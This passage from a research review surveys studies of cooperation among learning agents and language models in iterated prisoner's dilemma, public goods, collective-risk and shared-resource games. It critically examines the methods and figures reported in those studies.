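| Cgcal | 4 | 1 |
| Loss aversion agent | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 5 |

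MegaMind chose from several "expert" personalities the one that seemed best against its current opponents. Cgcal, the winner, looked for common ground among the other agents while also considering its own expected profit. Only 26 rating points had separated the top five in the first stage, so their original order meant little. MegaMind's fall below the baseline is more striking, although three other ranking methods placed it fourth in the final, ahead of the baseline. Two other entries tried to detect copies of themselves or potential colluders. This had helped the Southampton team but did not help these two, which came 20th and 23rd in the first stage.

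Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher during development than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have fitted the development scenarios too closely. Participants also complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through, which makes the drop in scores harder to interpret.

### Faster training in SocialJax

Work on grid worlds has continued, partly because training has become much faster. SocialJax contains nine worlds, mainly adapted from Melting Pot 2.0, and runs them on graphics processors. Guo and colleagues report that it trains agents at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot with a common training library. A billion steps in Coins, one of the simpler worlds, take less than 3 hours instead of about 150. Researchers can therefore repeat training runs more often.

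Guo and colleagues also varied how much weight agents gave to one another's rewards. In Clean Up, agents that counted only their own reward earned nothing. Agents that weighted every player's reward equally had an average return of 970, while those that gave another player's reward half the weight of their own reached 1,780. A likely reason is that an agent rewarded for everything the group does cannot easily learn which of its own actions helped, and it can benefit from the others' work while doing nothing.

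SocialJax measures cooperative behaviour separately from returns, for example by counting the river tiles that agents clean or the apples they leave in Harvest. A high apple count does not always mean that the group benefits. Some agents trained to be altruistic left so many apples for others that the group's return fell, and in extreme cases they picked none.

The main SocialJax results come from agents playing with their training partners, so they do not test how agents deal with strangers. Not every study that uses Melting Pot tests this either. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and scores agents in four Melting Pot worlds but leaves out the test scenarios, because it studies teamwork with a shared reward. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) tests learners alongside teammates with pre-trained policies.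 Scores from these studies cannot be compared with results on the original scenarios, even when the world is the same.

### How the choice of partners affects the score

Testing agents with unfamiliar partners stops them from scoring well just by fitting in with the agents they trained with, but which behaviour scores well then depends on the background players the designers choose. In one Clean Up scenario, three focal players join four bots that spend much of their time cleaning and never object to free riders. Focal players who help clean lose points. Agapiou and colleagues intended this, because the bots already clean enough and the group gains most if the focal players eat. In another scenario the bots never clean, so the focal players must do all the cleaning. The average score of an agent that always cleans therefore depends on how many scenarios of each kind the designers include.

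The scale depends on a choice of reference agents as well. Melting Pot converts returns into scores with

score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

The worst return usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the best from one trained directly on the test scenario. In Coins, the random agent does so badly that every other agent looks good. With invented numbers, if the random agent gets −90 points and the best agent gets 10, an agent that never cooperates and gets 0 scores 0.9. Agapiou and colleagues warn that their Coins scores are misleading in this way, because none of the algorithms they tested had learned to cooperate there.

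The ranking of the algorithms also changed between versions. In 2021, V-MPO came first, OPRE second and A3C third. In 2022, a modified A3C came first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues mainly credit a component they added to A3C to keep very large and very small rewards on a common scale. But they also added scenarios and changed the computing set-up, so comparing the two rankings cannot isolate the component's effect.

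## The repeated prisoner's dilemma played by language models

The iterated prisoner's dilemma suits language models because they can play it without training on the game and can give each move in one word. Researchers differ in how they turn a model into a player. Some prompt it for a move in every round. Others prompt it in advance for a complete strategy, which they turn into code and enter in a tournament.

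### Asking for one move at a time

A model normally retains nothing between calls, so the software that runs the game has to describe the whole situation in every round. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, by Elif Akata and colleagues, uses a typical format. Each prompt starts with the rules in words, including what both players win for each pair of choices and that the game has ten rounds. It then lists both players' choices and winnings from each earlier round, and ends with a question about which option the model chooses. The software reads the answer, works out the points, adds the round to both players' histories and sends the next prompts.

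This prompt states no goal, so it leaves open what counts as playing well. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) told models to maximise their total score. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) told them to get as many points as possible in the long run. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) told small open models to maximise their points, but also told them that they were human and had limited ability to compute optimal strategies. A model that follows instructions closely may play differently under each prompt, even if the payoffs are the same.

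The amount of history in the prompt can also affect cooperation. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play 100 rounds against an opponent that always defected, so cooperating always earned fewer points than defecting. With the full history in the prompt, the model stopped cooperating within about ten rounds, but it soon began to cooperate more again, and after round 50 it always cooperated. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the end. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at the same rate with either amount of history, so this may have been a weakness of one older model with long prompts. A short history can also leave out the reason for a punishment. In *CoopEval*, models see only three rounds, so the defection that sets off grim trigger soon drops out of view, and a model can keep up the punishment only by relying on its own recent defections.

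A model may also prefer a certain word or letter for reasons that have nothing to do with the payoffs. Singh names the game in the prompt and asks the model to choose "cooperate" or "defect", which makes it easy for the model to draw on training text about the prisoner's dilemma. Akata and colleagues use letters such as J and F. Even neutral labels can bias the choice if their meaning and order never change. In the prompt that Gao and Raffo print, blue always means cooperation and always comes first. Qwen 2.5 7B chose blue in all 100 rounds with a fixed partner and in all 100 rounds with changing partners. It may have been cooperating or just naming the first option. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso guards against this by drawing a new pair of letters for each game and shuffling the order of the options in every round.

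Some replies contain no readable move. Gao and Raffo repeat the prompt until they get a valid letter, while Affonso excludes the game from the analysis, which happened in fewer than 1% of cases. Repeating the prompt can bias the result if a model's replies are harder to read when it defects. Suppose a model cooperates in half of its replies and defects in the rest, but adds an explanation to every second defection, making the reply invalid. Of every 100 replies, 50 are valid cooperations and 25 are valid defections, so the recorded cooperation rate after all the repeats is two thirds rather than half.

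A model can give a readable move without understanding the game. Fontana and colleagues tested understanding by asking questions with known answers throughout three 100-round games, such as what the lowest possible payoff is or how many points a player has so far. Llama 2 did badly on the running totals until the researchers added them to the prompt. With the final prompt, the three models answered most types of question with 80% to 100% accuracy.

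### Asking for a whole strategy

Willis and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete strategies instead of choosing each move. They prompted each model to describe strategies in plain language, specifying an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The model wrote 25 strategies for each attitude and then converted all 75 into Python programs. The programs played one another in the Axelrod library, in matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. If two models chose each move themselves, one match would take 2,000 calls. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models.

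Each model produces strategies under three kinds of prompt. The default prompt uses the language of game theory. The "prose" prompt describes a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the resulting strategy is then translated back into the game. Under the "refine" prompt, the model criticises and rewrites its default strategies.

Programs always give a readable move and never lose track of a long history. But the code may not do what the plain-language strategy describes, so a model may appear to play badly because it codes badly. The model must also replace any program that fails to run until it has 25 working ones, which may filter out complicated ideas. Zúñiga Bolívar used each company's own model to code that company's strategies, and acknowledges that this mixes skill at coding with skill at strategy. The generation step can also fail unnoticed. In the first version of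 the paper, two sets of strategies by Gemini 3.1 Pro contained only 21 and 7 programs instead of 75. Zúñiga Bolívar later regenerated both sets in full, which changed the most common outcome for one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

In this method, the researcher tells the model whether to write aggressive or cooperative strategies, and the tournament measures how well the two kinds do against each other. Move-by-move play instead measures whether the model chooses to cooperate. A model might score as cooperative in the tournament simply because it is bad at writing aggressive strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Willis and colleagues found such a weakness in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

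### Working out the strategy from the moves

When a model plays move by move, nobody has a program to read, so researchers have to infer the rule from the choices. A common way is to sort the decisions by what happened in the previous round and calculate a cooperation rate for each case. Payne and Alloui-Cros distinguish all four outcomes. Without errors, some familiar rules have these rates:

| Rule | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
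|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | never arises | never arises |
| Tit for tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pavlov | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All four rules have the same rate in the first column, so they produce the same moves if the partner never defects, and more rounds don't help tell them apart. For example, Qwen earned 300 points in 100 rounds of its fixed-partner game. With Gao and Raffo's payoffs, that is possible only if its partner cooperated every time too, so Qwen's perfect cooperation fits every rule in the table.

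To separate tit for tat from unconditional cooperation, the partner has to defect at least once before the last round. This often doesn't happen in a ten-round game between cooperative players. If the partner defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the chance of at least one defection in the first nine rounds is

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 9%

In a game of 100 rounds, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63%. A single defection gives the researcher only one informative reply. If the player replies by cooperating, it may be an unconditional cooperator or may be following a generous version of tit for tat that happened to forgive this time.

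Researchers can instead plan when the opponent defects. Akata and colleagues use an opponent that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. An unconditional cooperator cooperates in all ten rounds. Tit for tat defects only in round two, for a cooperation rate of 90%. Grim trigger cooperates only in round one, for a rate of 10%. Pavlov makes the same moves as grim trigger, because it switches to defection after the opponent defects, earns the temptation payoff in round two, and keeps defecting. Researchers need a different opponent to distinguish the two.

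Fontana and colleagues compare whole games with a list of known rules. For each rule, one can work out which move it would have made in every round, given the actual history. If someone following the rule slips with probability ε, and k of the n observed moves match its predictions, the likelihood of the moves is

(1 − ε)ᵏ × εⁿ⁻ᵏ

The method looks for the mixture of rules that makes the observed games most likely. It cannot distinguish between rules that predict the same moves, since their likelihoods are equal. It is also limited to the rules on its list (eight in Fontana and colleagues' study), so the best match may still describe the model's play poorly.

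### Results from older models

GPT-4 cooperated in the first round with an opponent that defected only in that round, then defected in every later round. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, and GPT-4 played the same way when they changed the letters naming the options, the cover story or the stated goal. Because the prompt announced ten rounds, constant defection was also the equilibrium. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again. However, GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round or when they varied the continuation probability, so it probably wasn't using backward induction.

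Fontana and colleagues had models play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and repeated each game 100 times. Llama 3 almost always cooperated when the opponent always did, but otherwise cooperated in less than 30% of rounds. Its moves best fitted grim trigger, a strategy that defects permanently after the opponent's first defection, which usually comes early against a random opponent. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also played like grim trigger against hostile opponents, but were closer to unconditional cooperation when the opponent cooperated in more than about 60% of rounds.

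Payne and Alloui-Cros made the length of the game uncertain. In most of their tournaments, the population started with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and strategies that scored above average then gained copies. The prompt gave the probability that the game would end after each round, and no game lasted more than 30 rounds. With Axelrod's payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the probability of another round is at least 0.5, so players had good reason to cooperate in the first two of these tournaments but not in the third.

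| Continuation probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini thus responded to the shorter games much as theory recommends. In the last tournament it grew to 16 of the 24 agents, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. After a round in which only its partner had defected, GPT-4o mini cooperated one time in six and retaliated the other five. These figures, from Payne and Alloui-Cros, don't support their description of its play there as unconditional cooperation. The short games explain its high cooperation rate more simply. At a continuation probability of 0.25, the average game has 1.33 rounds, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves. A player that always opens with cooperation will therefore have a high rate even if it retaliates whenever it can. GPT-4o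 mini's mistake was to keep opening with cooperation when the other player had little reason to reciprocate.

The models also had to explain each move before making it. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. Gemini referred to the length of the game more often than GPT-4o mini did. When the continuation probability was 0.75, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the moves where it mentioned the length and in 81.6% of the others. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning shaped the decisions. They may be right, but the correlation could also arise because a model mentions the approaching end when it is already about to defect.

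Sorting moves by the previous round doesn't remove the influence of the opponents either. In the tournament with a continuation probability of 0.90, GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5% of the time after rounds in which only its partner had defected. The rate was 47.3% in another tournament with the same continuation probability, where it faced Gemini, Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a strategy that estimates which rule its opponent is following. The prompt contained up to 20 earlier moves, so the model could take more into account than the last round. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these sets of rates "strategic fingerprints", but a model's rates can vary considerably with its opponents. They ran each tournament only once.

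### Twenty-five models in one study

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and collected 826,990 decisions. The games also covered coordination, trust, bargaining, auctions and risk. The models' coordination scores varied little, from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These rates combine ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, one game about a shared resource, one about a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and one about whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. A model's rate is therefore not its rate in the prisoner's dilemma, although Affonso labels it that way in the paper's opening figure. The bar game is not a social dilemma in the usual sense, since staying at home is better only if many others go.

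Most of the ten games had ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number. The next table shows how some of the models responded to their partners and to the approaching end of the game. All figures are cooperation rates in per cent.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
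| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns in the tenth and final round. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in more than half of their final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds up to the ninth but never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly cooperated in any round. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also almost stopped cooperating in the last round, but they don't meet the definition of the second pattern because they cooperated in less than half of the ninth rounds. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by nearly half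 in the last round, so the first pattern does not hold for all the large Claude models.

In Affonso's interpretation, the Claude models that cooperate to the end treat cooperation as valuable in itself, whereas Gemini 3 Pro cooperates only as long as it benefits from doing so. The final round is a good test of this difference because defecting there cannot be punished. But Affonso concedes that the Claude models may simply not have applied backward induction. GPT-4 also ignored the last round, and it ended up defecting.

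Affonso's classification of models by how they respond to their partners is weaker. Affonso calls a model a "grudge-holder", comparable to grim trigger, if it cooperates more than 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and less than 3% of the time after its partner defects. By this definition tit for tat is a grudge-holder, with rates of 100% and 0%, although it forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. Detecting a grudge requires looking at what a model does after its partner has returned to cooperation. Affonso also puts GPT-4.1 among the more forgiving "strict reciprocators", even though it cooperates only 1.5% of the time after a defection, which is below the 3% limit and below the 2.8% of Gemini 3 Pro, a model classified as a grudge-holder.

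Defecting in round ten also lowers the rate at which a model cooperates after its opponent cooperates. Against an unconditional cooperator, a player that returns every cooperative move through round nine and then defects has returned eight of nine, or 89%. The 11-point shortfall does not reflect a grudge.

Affonso found that cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models but rose across Google's Flash models. OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Nano, an even smaller model, had a rate of 1.5%. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. All of these models faced the same kinds of opponents, so the comparisons are reasonably fair. Neither trend holds consistently among the larger models. OpenAI's rate went from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0%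 for GPT-5.3 and back up to 48.4% for GPT-5.4, while Google's fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Comparisons between small and large models are less fair. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, five times per pairing. To save money, Affonso had the nine larger models play only the fixed strategies, and only once each. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, cooperated in 39.8% of its decisions, about 30 points less than the large Claude models. But its partners had cooperated in the previous round only half of the time, compared with 72% for the partners of Opus 4.6. If Haiku had kept its own two response rates but met cooperation as often as Opus did, it would have cooperated in

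0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

of rounds after the first, instead of 37%. Opus cooperated in 68% of those rounds. The different mix of partner moves therefore accounts for nearly half of the gap. Part of that mix is Haiku's own doing, since many opponents retaliate when it defects, so the calculation cannot say exactly how much of the gap comes from the choice of opponents.

Affonso also calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. This fits Anthropic, whose four large models lie within 2.5 points of one another, but not OpenAI or Google, whose models are spread over most of the range. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in the 25 published rates. Random groups of models of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, so the developer predicts less than Affonso's description suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about as often with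 extra reasoning before each move as without it.

### Populations of written strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar used the written strategies to test which attitude would take over a population of 12 agents. Each agent has one attitude and, for every match, draws one of the 25 strategies for that attitude at random. The simulation follows the Moran process, a standard model of evolution in small populations. At each step, the software picks an agent to copy, favouring those with high scores, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. A run ends when all 12 agents have the same attitude. Unlike Axelrod's replicator calculation, this process involves chance, so Zúñiga Bolívar ran it 500 times for each set of conditions.

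If all attitudes scored equally well, each would win a share of runs equal to its share of the starting population. Aggressive agents would win 33% of runs when they start with four of the 12 places, and 67% when they start with eight. The table shows how often they won in games without errors.

| Model | Start with 4 of 12: default / prose / refine | Start with 8 of 12: default / prose / refine |
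|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% / 5% / 23% | 12% / 32% / 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% / 24% / 21% | 24% / 65% / 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% / 19% / 27% | 36% / 60% / 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% / 12% / 4% | 22% / 46% / 28% |

Aggressive agents did worse than chance in every case. Many of the cooperative strategies retaliated, which limited how much aggressive agents could exploit them, and aggressive agents earned little from one another. With the default prompt, two of Claude's aggressive agents averaged 1 point a round against each other, while two cooperative agents averaged 2.98.

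When each attitude started with four agents, cooperative agents took over in 39% to 70% of runs. They were the most common winners in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents won most often in the other two. This count matters less than how rarely aggressive agents won, because cooperative and neutral strategies are often almost indistinguishable under the default prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other at least 99% of the time, and each attitude took over in 49% of runs, with neutral agents ahead by four runs in 500.

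The results with the default prompt resemble those of Willis and colleagues for earlier models, where aggressive agents starting in equal numbers won 4% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14% with ChatGPT-4o. When Zúñiga Bolívar made one move in ten flip by accident, aggressive agents won more often in all twelve combinations with equal starting numbers. When they started with eight of the 12 places, they won 52% to 77% of runs. In the published table, they exceeded the 67% expected by chance in three combinations, one of them only just, although the text reports only two. Errors therefore removed much of the cooperative agents' advantage but seldom gave aggressive agents an advantage.

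Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model is the strongest correlate of the outcome, but warns that the study's design cannot show why. The kind of prompt mattered at least as much. With eight aggressive agents at the start, switching Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the default to the refine prompt raised the aggressive agents' share of victories from 12% to 59%, a larger difference than between any two models given the same prompt. One of the paper's comparisons between companies mixes the two effects, because it sets Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt (65%) against Claude with the default prompt (12%). With the prose prompt, Claude's figure is 32%.

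Agents can also keep cooperating when the aggressive attitude wins. After Claude refined its strategies, two of its aggressive agents earned an average of 2.43 points a round against each other, much closer to the 3 points of steady cooperation than to the 1 point of steady defection. Its aggressive strategies cooperated only 16 percentage points less often than its cooperative ones, compared with 56 percentage points under the default prompt. Many of the runs that Zúñiga Bolívar counts as aggressive for this model therefore ended with agents that cooperated most of the time.

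## Public goods and shared-resource games

Reciprocity is harder to use in a larger group than in a two-player game, because a player who stops cooperating in response to a defector also hurts the members who cooperated. Researchers have tested language models in three kinds of group game with this problem: public goods games, games in which the group has to reach a target, and games in which players share a resource that regrows.

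### Retaliation in a group

Suppose four players hold one unit each and the multiplier is 2. If all contribute, the pot grows to 8 and each player gets 2. If one player keeps its unit, the pot grows to 6 and each player gets 1.5 from it, so the free rider ends with 2.5 and the contributors with 1.5. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 1. The marginal return is 2/4 = 0.5, so contributing leaves a player half a unit worse off, whatever the others do.

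If one of the three contributors retaliates against the free rider by keeping its own unit, the free rider's payoff drops from 2.5 to 2, but the two remaining contributors drop from 1.5 to 1, although they did nothing wrong. The retaliator gains half a unit. Players who see only the total cannot tell this retaliation from selfishness, and if they respond by keeping their own units, contributions soon collapse.

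In theory, grim trigger can still sustain cooperation. For n players and a multiplier of k, the earlier derivation gives the threshold

δ ≥ (n − k) / (k(n − 1))

which is one third in this example. But a single lapse then ends all contributions for good.

Paid punishment lets players target the free rider. If each unit spent on punishment takes three units from its target, the three contributors can cancel the free rider's gain of half a unit by spending a total of a sixth of a unit. Each contributor would still prefer the others to pay, so punishment creates a second dilemma.

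Experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter are the usual human baseline for public goods games. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, recounts that people in these experiments contributed more when they could pay to punish one another. Without punishment, people typically contribute about half of their endowment in the first round and less in later rounds. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a standard version of the game, with four players, ten rounds and a marginal return of 0.4. Their contributions stayed level or rose at every size. The result of a comparison with people therefore depends on whether it uses the first round, the last round or the average.

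### Contributions with and without sanctions

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used the four-player game with a multiplier of 2. Each model decided once whether to contribute in each of 100 trials. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 trials, while o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in 100 and its reasoning version in 2. The differences were smaller for DeepSeek's models (23 without reasoning and 0 with it) and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (99 without extended thinking and 93 with it). Since the game had only one round, keeping the unit was the dominant choice, and o1 was closer to equilibrium than GPT-4o.

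Groups of four agents then played ten rounds, with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. The prompt did not give the number of rounds and described future interactions as uncertain. Groups of four GPT-4o agents almost always contributed and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time and earned an average of 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents. Over the rounds, o1 gradually contributed more and GPT-4o contributed less. Cooperation in groups with two of each model fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

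The published earnings of 3,932 and 740 exaggerate the difference in total wealth. With a multiplier of 2, a group that always contributes can end up with at most twice as much as one that never does. These earnings differ by a factor of more than five, so they apparently count only what a group gained beyond its endowment.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) added sanctions to the public goods game by letting agents pay to reward or punish one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot. The software multiplied each pot by 1.6 and shared it among the group's members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent either gave the recipient one token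 as a reward or took away three as a punishment. If nobody spent tokens on sanctions, an agent earned 52 tokens a round when everybody contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

Because agents chose their group, the marginal return changed with group size during the game. It was 1.6/7, or 0.23, when all seven agents were together, and 0.8 in a group of two. An agent alone in its group would get back 1.6 tokens for each token it contributed, so it would face no dilemma.

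The next table shows contributions and payoffs per round. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the total payoff, and rewards only move tokens between agents. The middle column therefore shows what each model would have earned with the same contributions but no punishment.

| Model | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Payoff without punishment (calculated) | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
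| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 |

All the reasoning models contributed less than the other models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count an agent as a free rider if it gives five tokens or fewer, which o1-mini did 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. The label fits o3-mini less well, because with low or medium reasoning it rarely or never gave so little and usually contributed about half its tokens. As its reasoning increased, its average contribution rose and its payoff fell. With high reasoning, it earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

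Three models contributed more than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o earned the most because its agents used only rewards. Most of the other models also rewarded more than they punished. In the human experiment on which the researchers based their design, people punished more often than they rewarded, chose the group with sanctions 93% of the time by the end, and contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama contributed about as much as people did, with hardly any punishment.

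### Reaching a target

In a collective-risk game, players contribute to a shared pool and may lose what they kept if the pool misses a target. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used six players with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units, and the group needs 120 in total. A player who has contributed x units ends with

40 − x, if the group reaches 120

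40 − x with probability 1 − p, otherwise 0, if it does not

The equal share is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes it, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 40(1 − p), so contributing is better for the group only when the risk p is above one half. Even then, everyone contributing nothing is still an equilibrium, because a single player cannot reach the target alone. But contributing is not dominated, unlike in a one-round public goods game. When the others have contributed just enough that one player's share decides whether the group reaches the target, contributing that share can also be in the player's own interest.

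Huynh and colleagues tested five models, each in groups made up of its own copies, at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1, with ten games at each level. At zero risk, contributing loses money and helps nobody. The second column of the table shows what each player contributed at zero risk, and the other columns cover all the risk levels. The best possible average payoff was 25.5.

| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff |
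|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. By contrast, human groups playing under the same rules in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1. A very cautious player might reasonably pay at low risk, but caution cannot explain paying at zero risk. In a separate condition where the prompt stated that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 units at a risk of 0.1.

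Average contributions poorly predict success in this game. Qwen typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so six copies collected about 108 units and missed the target. It contributed only about a tenth less than Gemini but earned little more than half as much. Grok contributed the most and earned the least because it kept contributing after the pool had reached the target.

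Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners. The model played exactly the moves that would earn it the most in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of these the best play happened to be the equal share. When the partners always contributed 4 units, they reached the target without help, yet Grok contributed another 16.2 units on average after the target was reached. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of this waste may come from poor arithmetic.

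Success also depended on the mix of models. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games, usually because Qwen contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude agents contributed slightly more than they needed to, enough to cover the same shortfall.

### Sharing a stock that regrows

In a common-pool resource game, players take from a stock instead of paying into a pot, and whatever they leave can grow back. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known version for language models. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. When the lake is full, the agents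 can catch 10 tons each, or 50 in total, without shrinking the stock.

The incentive resembles that of a public goods game. When the stock is below its limit, a ton left in the lake becomes two tons a month later. Shared equally among five agents, these two tons give 0.4 tons to the agent that left the fish, the same marginal return as in Teo's game. Unlike in a public goods game, however, agents can hold back too much, because leaving more than 50 tons adds nothing to the next month's stock.

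Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two equivalent scenarios about a pasture and a polluted river, with five runs per model in each scenario. A run counted as survival if the stock lasted 12 months. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3% (8 of 15 runs). Claude 3 Opus survived in 46.7% of its runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while most smaller models emptied the stock in the first month or two. These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

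In the experiments, the four most successful models overused the resource 22% more when they could not talk. Models survived four months longer on average when reminded of what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. In a separate test, each model had to choose a sustainable catch on its own, and accuracy on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. A model that collapses the lake's fish stock may therefore be greedy, or it may have failed to work out how much it can safely take.

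*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with eight of the models from the original study, three runs each. The same models passed and failed as before. GPT-4o survived all 12 months in every run but underused the resource, catching only 59% of the sustainable amount. The researchers also wrote a mathematically equivalent scenario in which housemates have to remove trash. Of the 11 models they tested in both scenarios, three survived every fishery run and eight survived every trash run.

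The experiments also included groups that mixed models. When all the agents were GPT-4o mini, they emptied the lake in the first month by taking 20 tons each. A single GPT-4o mini among four DeepSeek-V3 agents also overfished at first, but it cut back after they talked, and the group survived all three runs. With two GPT-4o minis and three DeepSeek agents, the group survived only one run in three. The agents first talk after the first catch, so persuasion can come too late when several of them overfish at the start.

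A small change in the payoffs may be enough to reverse a model's result. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a pool of 120 dollars that also doubles after each of 12 rounds. Agents earn one point for every 3 dollars they take and split whatever remains in the pool equally. GPT-4o mini survived all five runs of this game. Taking 3 dollars earns an agent 1 point but immediately reduces its share of the remainder by 0.75 points, so the temptation to take more is much weaker than in GovSim. This probably explains the different result, though the games differ in other ways too.

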